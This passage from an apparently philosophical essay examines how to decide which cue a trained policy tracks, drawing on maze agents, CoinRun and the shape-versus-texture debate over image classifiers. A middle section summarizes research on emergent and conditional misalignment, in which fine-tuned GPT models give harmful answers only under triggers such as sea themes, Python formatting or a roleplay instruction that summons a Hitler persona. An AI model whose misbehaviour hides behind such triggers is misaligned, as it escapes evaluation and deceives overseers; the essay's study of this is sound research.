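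The scores for objects follow the logistic rule, so among three objects, the choice rates for two pairs predict the rate for the third. If an agent prefers a red cross to a blue ring 73% of the time, and a blue ring to a black diamond 73% of the time, the scores in each pair differ by 1. The scores of the cross and the diamond should then differ by 2, and the agent should choose the cross over the diamond 88% of the time. An agent that used a different cue for each pair might instead prefer the diamond to the cross.

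The researchers tested the rule by fitting the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicting preferences in the rest. The predictions were 89.73% accurate, excluding near-ties, where the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points. This accuracy measures only the direction of each preference, so a prediction of 55% counts as correct even if the true figure is 95%.

We can use other results in the paper to check whether an object's score is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. Brown and Young measured how far various predictions were from the observed results, including episodes in which the agent reached neither object, with 0 meaning a perfect fit.

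| Basis of the prediction | Average misfit |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 |
| One value for each colour and shape, fitted to each agent | 0.125 |
| One score for each object, fitted to each agent | 0.092 |

Adding a colour value to a shape value achieves about 88% of the improvement from separate object scores, so a fixed weighting of the two cues describes most, but not all, of what these agents did. Even the object scores miss something systematic about particular pairs, because their misfit is larger than the roughly 0.01 that chance variation would produce with 100 episodes for each pair.

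Each result is also an average over 100 mazes. An agent that goes to the red cross 73% of the time might have a 73% chance of doing so in every maze, or it might follow a strict rule that depends on where the objects are, and its scores would be the same. So a fixed weighting can summarize an agent's average choices well even if the agent switches cues from one maze to the next.

### How training sets the weights

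Of the colours and shapes, crosses influenced the agents' later choices most, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, influenced them least. How much red mattered relative to shape depended on which shape it was paired with in training. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

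The order of training could matter too. Brown and Young took the agent trained on a red diamond and then trained it on a red cross. Its preference for red grew stronger, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. This is probably because going to red objects already earned the reward, so the agent had little reason to learn about crosses. Psychologists call a similar effect in animal conditioning "blocking".

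Reversing the order of two training goals could change the agent's preferences considerably when the goals shared a colour or shape, but had no strong effect when they had nothing in common. Across all 298 agents, order explained little of the variation. The researchers' method for predicting preferences from training history had a misfit of 0.151, compared with 0.153 for a version that ignored the order and 0.204 for one that used only the last stage.

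The comparisons between individual agents are less reliable than the averages, because Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments, agents that differed only in their random seed sometimes had opposite preferences.

### Language models that respond to context

Some language models are a clearer example of behaviour that changes with the circumstances. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that further training on insecure computer code could lead a model to give harmful or extreme answers on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues investigated whether common remedies remove this behaviour or only confine it to certain contexts.

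In one experiment, they wrote 3,000 recipes for fish dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and 3,000 ordinary recipes for other dishes. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. They then asked the models eight general questions, each in an ordinary version and in a version that mentioned fish or the sea.

The ordinary questions produced no misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues highlight three of the sea-themed questions for GPT-4o trained with 20% poisonous recipes. The model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked about making quick money in the maritime industry, 1.4% when asked about guests for a seafood dinner, and 8.7% when asked about boredom on a fishing trip. Training had linked poison to fish only in recipes, but the models also gave misaligned answers to sea-themed questions on other subjects.

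The effect was larger with a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time if instructed to format the answer as Python code. Without the instruction, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even in mixtures with 90% insecure code.

Most of these models' answers were still harmless when the instruction was present, so the models did not simply change from one behaviour to another. We could also describe the instruction as one more cue with a large fixed weight. For GPT-4o, an increase from 0.4% to 22.3% is a gap of about 4.3 on the logistic scale.

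A rough comparison suggests that how strongly a policy responds to context depends on its training. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, a coding context raised the rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65%, a gap of about 2 in log-odds. If mixing in harmless conversation had only lowered the general rate, a coding context would have raised it by the same gap, from 0.4% to about 3%. The observed rate was 22.3%, which suggests that the mixture also taught the model to distinguish the contexts, although the two experiments may not be fully comparable.

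Dubiński and colleagues similarly propose that training has a general effect on behaviour and a further effect that depends on the context, and that the usual remedies mostly reduce the general one. For example, they trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With the coding instruction, it gave them only 0.41% of the time, but that was about ten times the rate without it.

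A model may confine a behaviour to one context even if its training data include no contrasting one. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* describes three families of models trained only on harmful examples that all contained a trigger. Both "behave harmfully" and "behave harmfully when the trigger is present" fit these data, much as two matched cues fit the levels of CoinRun. Without the trigger, misalignment rates fell from baselines of 9.5% to 23.5%, which suggests that the models learned the rule that depends on the trigger.

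### Which feature of the context matters?

To state a switching rule fully, we have to identify the circumstance that makes the policy switch. This can raise the original problem again, because several features of the training context may always have occurred together.

Dubiński and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4.1 on mostly ordinary data, with 90 examples whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Throughout training, the models received the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." This was meant to stop them from adopting the character when the instruction was absent, and it worked in nine of the ten models. When the instruction was restored, those nine gave Hitler's name almost every time they were asked their name, provided the question also used the answer format from the 90 examples.

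In training, the instruction's meaning and wording always occurred together. The researchers separated them by telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters. This instruction shares several words with the original but has the opposite meaning. It also brought the character back at substantial rates, so the models were responding at least partly to the wording. Different models also responded to different features. When the instruction was to be funny while roleplaying, some never gave Hitler's name and others gave it up to 90% of the time.

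Researchers who don't vary the feature that makes a policy switch cues may miss the switch. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* examines seven training set-ups and warns that changing the prompt between training and testing can distort conclusions about what a model has learned. A model that behaves well in such a test may still behave badly when the training context returns.

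### Several cues as signs of one thing

A mixed verdict may also mean that we have described the cues at the wrong level. Spurrett's *The Natural History of Desire* explains Kim Sterelny's distinction between "detection systems", in which a single cue in the environment leads directly to a response, and robust tracking, which is sensitive to more than one feature of the environment. A cockroach, for example, detects an attacking toad by the gust of air that the toad's head produces. A reed warbler deciding whether to throw an egg out of its nest takes account of the egg's size, when it appeared and whether a cuckoo has been nearby.

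If experimenters separated the warbler's cues, size might decide some cases and a recent cuckoo sighting others. The bird uses both as signs of a cuckoo's egg, and we would not normally conclude that it tracks size to one degree and sightings to another. It can track the presence of a cuckoo's egg more reliably because it does not depend on a single sign.

The maze agent might similarly be tracking the cheese and using the corner as a sign of where the cheese is likely to be. If so, it should rely on the corner mainly when it cannot tell where the cheese is. But the image shows the whole maze, and the agent sometimes passes the turning to the cheese and continues towards the corner. This explanation could still be correct if the network has trouble detecting distant cheese, but that would need independent evidence.

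Robust tracking is also a reason to expect more reliable signs to have more weight. It does not explain the weights that Brown and Young's agents gave to colour and shape, since both perfectly predicted the reward in training.

### Can a switching rule be a single cue?

Another way to remove a mixed verdict is to describe the cue more finely. Sterelny's example is a vervet monkey that sees a martial eagle and may hide, prepare to fight or just become more alert, depending on the situation. Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, takes up Sterelny's own point that the monkey may be making finer distinctions. It might have one response to "martial-eagle-imminent" and another to "martial-eagle-far-away". By the same reasoning, an agent that goes to the cheese when the cheese is close and to the corner otherwise might be responding to a single cue, "nearby cheese".

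A network without memory can always be redescribed this way, because any switching rule amounts to one complicated property of the current image. If every such property counted as a cue, every policy would track exactly one cue, and there could be no mixed verdicts.

Papineau prefers to ask whether the same representation leads to different behaviour when the animal has different motivations. An animal that sees a fruit tree may shelter under it when hot and climb it when hungry. The two responses differ because the animal's needs differ, even if it sees the tree in the same way both times.

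Mini and colleagues altered the maze agent's activations and made it more likely to go to the corner in an unchanged maze. This is similar to varying hunger while keeping the image fixed, although the agent has no hunger. Since they could strengthen the corner's influence and weaken the cheese's separately, describing the agent as responding to two cues is more informative than describing it as responding to one complicated cue.

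### In-between cases of belief

A person can also have some of the dispositions that go with a belief and lack others. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, holds that to believe something is to match, closely enough, the cluster of dispositions we associate with that belief, including dispositions to act, to draw conclusions and to have certain conscious experiences.

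One of his examples is Ellen, who learned Spanish at school and sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. But when she talks about a male anarchist, she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine. Another is Geraldine, whose son smokes marijuana. Over lunch with a friend, she sincerely denies that he does. But when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she is suspicious and sees through his denials.

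Schwitzgebel argues that these women are in between believing and not believing, and that this differs from having a middling degree of confidence. A person who is 60% confident about an election is unsure whenever she thinks about it, whereas Geraldine is confident of one thing in some situations and of the opposite in others. Averaging her responses would hide this, just as a figure of 70% hides the difference between an agent that chooses at random and one that switches cues depending on the situation.

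He also holds that once we have described all of someone's relevant dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes. Which short description is best depends on our purpose. If we want to know which side Ellen would take in a debate about grammar, we can say that she believes the rule. If we want to know whether she will make mistakes in conversation, that description would be misleading.

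The comparison with policies is useful, and it does not require attributing conscious experiences to a maze agent. A mechanist can still say that the network's internal processing is a further fact. But the 11 channels in the maze network mark where the cheese is without determining whether the agent will go there. That is a reason to include them in a fuller description of the agent, but it does not make "the cheese" the correct answer in mazes where the agent ignores it.

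### Whether a stable profile answers the question

We can define a policy's profile as a description of how its choices depend on each cue and on the circumstances. If the policy follows the same cue throughout the relevant class of tests, the profile answers the question of which cue it tracks. If the results are mixed, we can replace that question with others, such as how much each cue matters and when.

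A description of how the maze agent's choices vary with the cheese's distance from the corner tells us more about the policy than calling it "71% cheese-seeking". The agent's success rate of 71.4% depends on where the experimenters put the cheese. If they had put it farther from the corner more often, the rate would presumably have fallen without any change in the policy. The description by distance could apply to both those mazes and the original ones.

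A profile must also be much simpler than the behaviour it describes, as Brown and Young's 24 scores are. If no short description predicted a policy's choices much better than its average does, we would have little reason to say the policy tracks the cues by degree or by circumstance.

Schwitzgebel describes a person who, for no clear reason, greatly enjoys ice cream on some occasions and detests it on others. We want to know whether she really likes it, but there may be no satisfying answer. An agent's designers may be similarly dissatisfied with a mixed verdict, and they have practical reasons to want a simple answer. If they need to know whether the agent will reliably pursue the target, a mixed profile shows that it will not, and a good one also shows where it is likely to fail.

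Even a very stable profile holds only for the circumstances that someone has varied. Dubiński and colleagues' models consistently gave harmless answers to the ordinary questions. More such questions would have made the profile look more secure without revealing the effect of fish or Python code.

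## Do different ways of separating two cues give the same answer?

Experimenters can separate two matched cues in several ways, and a frozen policy might follow the target under one and the proxy under another. This is a different problem from mixed results within one kind of test, because each kind could give consistent results on its own. If the results differ between tests, someone who wants to use a policy's dispositions to settle which cue it tracks has to say which tests count and why.

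### Four ways to separate cues

Most experiments use one of these methods:

- They move one cue and leave both in the situation, as when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin.
- They remove or weaken one cue and measure the loss of performance. This is a suppression test.
- They set the cues against each other, so that the policy cannot satisfy both. This is a cue-conflict test.
- They vary the strength of a cue, for example by making it larger, and record when the policy's choice changes.

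Two maze games by Abdel Sadek and colleagues show the difference between moving a cue and forcing a choice between two cues. In the first, a mouse learns to find cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. If the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse can visit the corner and still fetch the cheese, because reaching the corner does not end the episode. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish during training, and collecting either one ends the episode. When the two are apart, a mouse that goes to the dish first never gets the cheese.

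For yes-or-no cues, removing one cue is the same test as making the two conflict, because if T is present and P is absent, T indicates yes and P indicates no. The methods differ when there are more than two possible responses. Removing the texture from a photograph of a cat leaves a network with no evidence from texture, whereas giving the cat an elephant's skin adds evidence for a different answer.

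An experimenter can also separate the same two cues by changing different parts of the set-up. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each step of an agent's interaction with its environment into five components: the starting state, the agent's observation, the execution of its chosen action, the dynamics of the environment and the reward. Moving the coin changes the starting state, while making the end wall permeable changes the dynamics. Leaving the coin in place but erasing it from the agent's image would change the observation. None of the studies selected for the taxonomy tests a change in observation or in the execution of actions.

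### A definition that many shifts satisfy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define, in general terms, the shifts that separate a target from a proxy. They build on their definition of non-distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy optimally is also optimal for the target. A level is *C-distinguishing*, for a constant C of at least zero, if some policy that is optimal for the proxy earns a return on the target more than C below the best possible.

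In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, the share of C-distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment, where 0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1. All other levels in both distributions are non-distinguishing.

This definition does not specify how the cues are separated. When β = 1, any distribution over C-distinguishing levels qualifies. Even with only two such levels, infinitely many shifts qualify, because deployment can mix the two levels in any proportions.

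The choice among these shifts can affect the result. To see where trained mice succeeded, the researchers fixed the walls and starting square of one maze and tried 122 positions for the cheese. Some policies did badly at certain positions, called "blind spots", so testing only those positions would lead to a different verdict than testing the others.

The definition also covers levels that reveal little about the policy. Suppose walls seal off the corner but leave the cheese within reach. No policy can reach the corner, so all policies are equally good at reaching it, including some that avoid the cheese. The level therefore counts as distinguishing, although we don't know what a mouse that pursues the corner would do there. Including such levels is acceptable when the aim is to identify where training could penalize pursuit of the proxy. But deciding which cue a policy tracks requires a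 further rule for choosing among distinguishing levels.

### Cat shapes with elephant skin

A long dispute about image classifiers shows how much the choice of test can matter. In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and texture nearly always go together, so both help to predict the label. People mostly classify objects by shape, so we can treat shape as the target and texture as the proxy. The dispute is mainly about convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These networks apply small filters across the whole image.

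In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first removed texture by turning photographs of objects into black silhouettes or outlines. Four networks recognized these images much less well than people did. This was weak evidence that the networks relied on texture, because networks often do badly on any images that look very different from their training photographs.

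The researchers therefore put the two cues in conflict by combining photographs of objects with images of textures, using a method that repaints one image in the style of another. This gave them 1,280 pictures, such as one of a cat with elephant skin. They used only source images that all four networks had classified correctly. People and networks then assigned each picture to one of 16 categories.

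Counting only answers that matched one of the two cues, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The network ResNet-50 chose the texture 77.9% of the time, and the other three networks chose it between 57.1% and 82.8% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks to recognize.

They also trained a ResNet-50 on repainted photographs in which texture no longer predicted the label. It chose the shape 81% of the time, so a preference for texture is not built into the network's design. But this second network had different weights, so it was a different policy, and its result doesn't show whether the first network's preference would have survived a different test.

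### The same network with less texture in the picture

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, found that it would not. They pointed out that the repainting spreads texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. They tested an unchanged ResNet-50 on the original pictures and on altered versions.

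First they made the background white. Then they also shrank the object, which reduces its texture faster than its outline. Halving its width and height leaves a quarter of its area but half its outline.

| Pictures | Shape's share of decisions | Classified by either cue | Classified by shape | Classified by texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 65.8% | 14.1% | 51.7% |
| White background | 66.3% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 22.3% |
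| White background, object at 50% | 87.7% | 57.1% | 50.1% | 7.0% |
| White background, object at 25% | 89.1% | 42.7% | 38.0% | 4.7% |

The last two columns are shares of all the pictures, calculated from the first two columns. Whitening the background reversed the network's preference, and the network named the shape about three times as often as before. The final step is harder to interpret because shape's share of decisions rose slightly, but the network named the shape less often because it recognized fewer of the pictures.

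Two tests that both used a white background to remove background texture gave opposite answers. Networks preferred shape in Wolff and Wolff's test, but the paper reports that they preferred texture when Geirhos and colleagues filled plain silhouettes with it. Wolff and Wolff suggest that a silhouette loses the contours inside an object, which their own pictures kept.

Wolff and Wolff also trained networks on artificial images that each contained two features from a set of simple shapes, colours and textures. The networks preferred features that occupied more pixels, whatever their type. When the researchers swapped the sizes of the large and small features, the preferences reversed. This makes it difficult to design a neutral conflict test, because every picture gives each cue some strength, and an experimenter can change which cue the network prefers by changing those strengths.

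Conflict tests can give different results for the same network design. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (Anilkumar Girija, 2026) reports a texture preference of 55.11% for a standard ResNet-50, well below the original 77.9%. Differences in the test pictures or training might explain the gap.

### Taking a cue away

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that researchers should measure how much accuracy a network loses when a cue is weakened, instead of forcing it to choose between cues. Like Wolff and Wolff, they object that texture filled the entire picture in the original experiment. They add that this "texture" included colours and small shapes, so it was still mixed with other cues. The people in that experiment also answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to rely on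 shape.

Their own experiment used 800 photographs in 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid of squares and shuffled them. A 3-by-3 grid mainly breaks up the object's overall outline, or global shape, while a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up its parts, or local shape. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but preserves strong edges. They also converted the photographs to greyscale. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

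| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that standard convolutional networks depend mostly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. They also suppressed two cues at a time, so that they wouldn't overlook a cue just because another could replace it. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower with only texture, and very low with only colour.

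However, the difference between 28% and 80% depends on how much of each cue the experimenters removed. Burgert and colleagues measured this on scales where an untouched photograph scores 1. The 6-by-6 shuffle reduced the shape score to 0.18, while the filter, at almost the same settings as in the main experiment, reduced the texture score only to 0.52. The two scales measure different properties, so we can't compare the numbers directly, but they give no reason to think the two interventions were equally severe. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that they weakened the cues without eliminating them, and that shuffling may introduce artificial block patterns that affect the network.

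### A conflict test without the conflict

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tried to repair the original test. They object that a ratio hides how well a network uses either cue. A network that recognizes 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same shape preference, 80%, as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. They also object to considering only some of the labels a network can give. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", a test that excludes the label "rabbit" will count the network as having recognized a cat.

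Kim and colleagues collected 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten were categories with a distinctive shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten had a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. From these they made pictures that present shape or texture in as pure a form as possible. They scored each network by where the correct label came in its full ranking of labels: first place scores 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. Texture preference is then

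average texture score / (average texture score + average shape score).

On this measure, a ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original test. Part of the reason is that the tests measure different things. The original recorded which cue the network followed when both were present, while the new one compares how well the network recognizes each cue in its pure form, which makes it more like a suppression test. Kim and colleagues also chose categories and pictures so that people and networks could recognize both cues well, and a test balanced in this way tends to give a ratio near one half.

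Their separate scores for shape and texture are more informative than the ratio. For example, they stored the numbers inside networks with less and less precision, from 32 bits down to 2. As precision fell, the networks' preference for shape appeared to increase on the original test but decreased on the new one. The separate scores showed that the networks had become worse at recognizing both cues.

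### Matching the damage

In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) are mainly concerned that Burgert and colleagues' interventions differ in severity. If blurring a photograph removes most of what distinguishes a cat from a dog, a network will do badly on it even if it relies little on texture. They therefore developed a damage index, which estimates how much harder an intervention makes it to tell the categories apart.

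They first describe every image by a fixed set of measurements of its coarse and fine detail, without using a neural network. Using only the clean images, they find the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories. They then apply the same combinations to the altered images and calculate

J = scatter between categories / scatter within categories.

A high J means that images of the same category lie close together and far from the others. The index is

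SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(clean).

Suppose J is 4 for the clean images, 3 after a mild blur and 1 after a strong shape distortion. The index is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25 for the blur and 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 for the distortion, so comparing the network's accuracy under the two would be unfair. A fair comparison would use a weaker distortion that also leaves J at 3.

Jiang and colleagues applied this method to five convolutional networks. At similar levels of damage, all five lost more accuracy when texture was weakened than when shape was disrupted. On this evidence, the networks rely more on texture than on shape, which contradicts Burgert and colleagues' conclusion.

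However, Jiang and colleagues changed the methods of suppressing each cue as well as the matching. They weakened texture with a Gaussian blur instead of the bilateral filter, and disrupted shape by bending the image smoothly instead of shuffling squares. At one representative setting of each new method, and without matching, four of the five networks kept less of their accuracy under the blur than under the bending. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% under the blur and 72% under the bending. The choice of methods may therefore explain much of the disagreement.

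The blur also weakens shape, reducing its score to 0.66 in Burgert and colleagues' measurements, compared with 0.80 for the bilateral filter. A network that depends on small contours would do worse on blurred images even if it made little use of texture. To find out how much the matching matters, someone would have to apply the index to the original filter and shuffle.

Jiang and colleagues say their conclusion is limited to the methods, networks and images they tested, and to the measurements behind the index. Those measurements may not capture the information a network uses, although three other measures of separation gave broadly similar trends.

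### Preference and reliance

Some of these results only appear to conflict. Jiang and colleagues distinguish a network's preference (which cue it follows when the cues disagree) from its reliance (how much its success on ordinary images depends on each cue). A driver who follows her satnav whenever it contradicts her memory, yet gets home easily if it breaks, prefers the satnav but hardly relies on it.

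A network can likewise prefer texture but rely more on shape. Suppose it recognizes the texture in 60% of photographs and the shape in 95%, independently of each other. It uses the texture whenever it recognizes it, and the shape otherwise. Suppose also that it never guesses correctly, and that altering one cue does not affect its recognition of the other.

In pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, the network follows the texture 60% of the time and the shape in 95% of the remaining 40%, or 38% overall. Texture accounts for 60/98, or about 61%, of the decisions that match either cue. On ordinary photographs, the network is right 98% of the time. Its accuracy falls to 95% without texture and to 60% without shape.

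Preference and reliance are different dispositions of one frozen policy. Geirhos and colleagues could therefore be right that standard networks prefer texture in their pictures, and Burgert and colleagues could also be right that the same networks rely more on shape. Asking which result reveals the cue a network really tracks assumes that one of these dispositions better deserves to be called tracking, but the term could cover both.

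The distinction does not reconcile Burgert and colleagues with Jiang and colleagues, who reach opposite conclusions about reliance. The trouble is that "without texture" could mean several things. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, describe a similar problem in epidemiology. They argue that observational studies of obesity and mortality leave the causal question ill-defined because they do not specify which interventions on body mass they are comparing. Exercise and heavy smoking may both make a person thinner, but we would not expect them to have the same effect on her lifespan. Similarly, the accuracy a network loses without texture has no single value until we say how to remove the texture.

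### Small changes and natural changes

The smallest change that separates the two cues can fail to show which one a policy tracks, even though it might seem the best test because it stays closest to the situations in which the policy learned. In CoinRun, a very small change would put the coin on the ground just before the end wall. An agent that runs to the wall would pick up the coin on the way, so its behaviour would look the same whichever cue it tracked.

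The size of a change also depends on how we measure it. When Jiang and colleagues moved a photograph five pixels sideways, two standard measures of how well an image preserves shape fell sharply, even though the object's shape had not changed.

The philosophy of dispositions raises a further problem. Manley and Wasserman's *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008) lists "accidental closeness" among the difficulties for defining a disposition by a single conditional. Suppose a sturdy concrete block has one weak spot and happens to hang with that spot directly above a spike. It would break if it fell, but we would not call it fragile. Similarly, if a maze agent has a blind spot just outside its training levels, the nearest test would give a misleading impression of how it behaves in most mazes.

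Another proposal is to use the most natural change. Geirhos and colleagues preferred repainted pictures to silhouettes partly because their statistics are closer to those of ordinary photographs. But no animal has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, while anyone can see a cat in silhouette against a bright window. We would have to decide whether "natural" means having the statistics of a photograph or looking like something people see in the world before we could use this rule to choose between the tests.

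### Requiring every test to agree

Under a more cautious rule, a policy tracks a cue only if it follows that cue in every shift that separates the cues. This is a sensible standard for someone who wants a guarantee. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define regret as the shortfall from the best possible return. They prove that a policy comes within ε of the best return on every distribution of levels if and only if its worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest that any policy can achieve.

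The rule is too strict as a criterion for tracking. If a mouse ran to the cheese in 121 of the 122 positions and to the corner in the other one, the rule would not settle which of the two it tracks, although "it tracks the cheese" would describe its behaviour well.

The rule is more useful for weaker claims. The image tests give different answers about whether shape or texture influences a standard ResNet-50 more, but they all indicate that it uses both. Even in the original conflict test, 22.1% of its decisions followed the shape, and its accuracy fell when experimenters weakened either cue.

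### Weighting by expected use

We could instead give each shift a weight according to how often we expect it to occur where the policy will operate. Suppose an agent follows the proxy at a rate of 0.9 when experimenters move the target, 0.5 when they set the cues against each other, and 0.1 when they make the target much more conspicuous. If we expect these situations in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the overall rate is

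0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.70.

With the weights reversed, it is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30.

The agent mostly follows the proxy under the first set of weights and mostly does not under the second. More generally, for weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that sum to 1, the rate at which it follows the proxy is 0.5 + 0.4(w₁ − w₃). This rate is above half whenever the first shift is more common than the third, regardless of how common the second is.

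Manley and Wasserman's analysis of dispositions has a similar structure, since it requires the right response in a "suitable proportion" of cases. Vetter argues in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* that the descriptions of these cases must be maximally specific. For CoinRun, this would mean replacing three broad kinds of shift with a vast number of complete levels.

We would no longer have to sort levels into kinds, but we would still have to weight them, and counting them all equally is one choice of weights. A coin can be moved to many places but left out in only one way, so an equal count would give tests that move the coin far more influence than tests that remove it.

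### Is a weighted verdict a fact about the policy?

Once we have specified the tests, the three rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 depend only on the agent, while the figure of 0.70 also depends on the mixture of situations we choose. Similarly, a car's average fuel consumption depends on how much of the driving is in town and how much is on motorways, so two owners of identical cars can correctly report different averages.

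We can therefore treat "it tracks the proxy" as incomplete until someone specifies which distributions the claim covers. Friedl and colleagues define goal misgeneralization relative to a stated set of new distributions, so the same agent could misgeneralize on one set and pursue the intended goal on another.

Choosing the mixture according to where we plan to use the agent doesn't make tracking depend on our interests, as a critic may claim. Our interests only determine which question we ask. If a warehouse owner expects the first set of weights and a game designer expects the second, the agent's dispositions determine a different answer for each of them.

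Some comparisons between policies do not depend on the weights. If a second agent follows the proxy at rates of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.05 under the same three shifts, the first agent follows it more on any weights, because its rate is higher under every shift. A comparison with a third agent, whose rate is 0.6 under all three shifts, does depend on the weights. The first agent follows the proxy more than the third on the original weights (0.70 against 0.60) but less on the reversed weights (0.30 against 0.60).

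## Can a choice between cues be told from a failure to see or reach one?

A policy may follow the proxy in a test because the proxy attracts it more than the target does, or because it cannot see or reach the target. Langosco and colleagues raise the second possibility for CoinRun, where an agent trained with a fixed coin "might not recognize the coin" in another place. Such a policy may have only a partial disposition to follow the target that shows weakly, sometimes, or in a narrow range of conditions.

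An agent can miss the target in at least four ways:

- It does not detect the target, as must often have happened in the colour-shape maze, where shrinking the image could erase the line.
- It detects the target but cannot reach it.
- It could reach the target but responds to it weakly.
- It stops behaving coherently and pursues neither cue.

A count of successes may not reveal that a policy is pursuing a cue it cannot reach. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it did not need. The game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect those too.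 It could never reach them, so the number of keys it picked up would not show that the displayed keys were guiding its movements.

Success rates also fail to separate blindness from weak attraction. Let d be the share of levels in which an agent detects the coin, q the probability that it goes for a coin it has detected, and b the probability that it runs into an undetected coin by accident. It then gets the coin at a rate of

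d × q + (1 − d) × b.

Suppose b is 0.2. An agent that detects 20% of coins and always goes for them has a success rate of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%. An agent that detects every coin and goes for 36% of them has the same rate. To tell them apart, an experimenter could compare each agent's action probabilities in the same level with and without the coin. The first agent's probabilities would change in only a fifth of the levels.

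The invisible-coin baseline for CoinRun is an estimate of b. The original agent's better result could mean that it detected a few displaced coins or that it was weakly attracted to many. The experimenters counted how often agents died or got stuck, but they did this in the training levels, where the coin was usually at the end, so the count doesn't show which explanation is right.

An agent that never detected a displaced coin would be an easy case for the dispositional view. Its behaviour could not follow the coin, so the agent would not track it. Cases are harder when the limitation is patchy or temporary, or lies outside the policy.

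### If behaviour defines the goal, can a policy make a mistake?

Anyone who infers a policy's goal from its behaviour has to explain how the policy could ever fail to achieve it. Kripke raised this problem for dispositional accounts of meaning. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith always forgets to carry when she adds, so she answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that she means addition and got the sum wrong. But if her dispositions determine what she means, she means addition without carrying, and 28 is the right answer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, dispositionalists cannot reply that she intends to add and makes mistakes, because this assumes what her dispositions were supposed to establish.

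The same reasoning leads to odd conclusions about policies. If an agent gets stuck against the same piece of wall in every test, we would have to say that it tracks that piece of wall perfectly.

The usual answer is to assess an agent's competence separately from its goal. We can often see whether an agent gets round obstacles and moves efficiently before we decide what it is heading for. If it ends up at the proxy with these abilities intact, that is evidence about its goal, but its final position is little evidence if it has lost them. We can also identify mistakes by looking at the rest of an agent's behaviour. If an agent goes to the coin in every easy level and falls into a pit on the way to it in a hard one, we can count the fall as a failure because its other behaviour indicates that it was trying to reach the coin.

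I don't think this fully answers Kripke. Someone could still say that the agent tracks coins in easy levels and pits in hard ones, and we would have to reject this description as contrived. But it makes his objection much less troubling in practice, since researchers have far more evidence than a list of final answers.

In *Semantic Dispositionalism Without Exceptions*, Båve offers another way to allow for mistakes. People can fail to show a disposition because they are tired, drugged or distracted, because they hold an unusual philosophical theory, or because a neuron misfires. A definition that lists every such exception may never end, and replacing the list with "in normal circumstances" may reduce the definition to the trivial claim that people show the disposition except when they don't.

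Båve's solution is to tie each concept to a task so easy that people hardly ever get it wrong. To have the concept "and", a person must be ready to infer "snow is white" from "snow is white and grass is green", and to combine two separate claims into one. She need only make these inferences when she considers them and has no reason against them, and she can still have the concept despite occasional neural failures.

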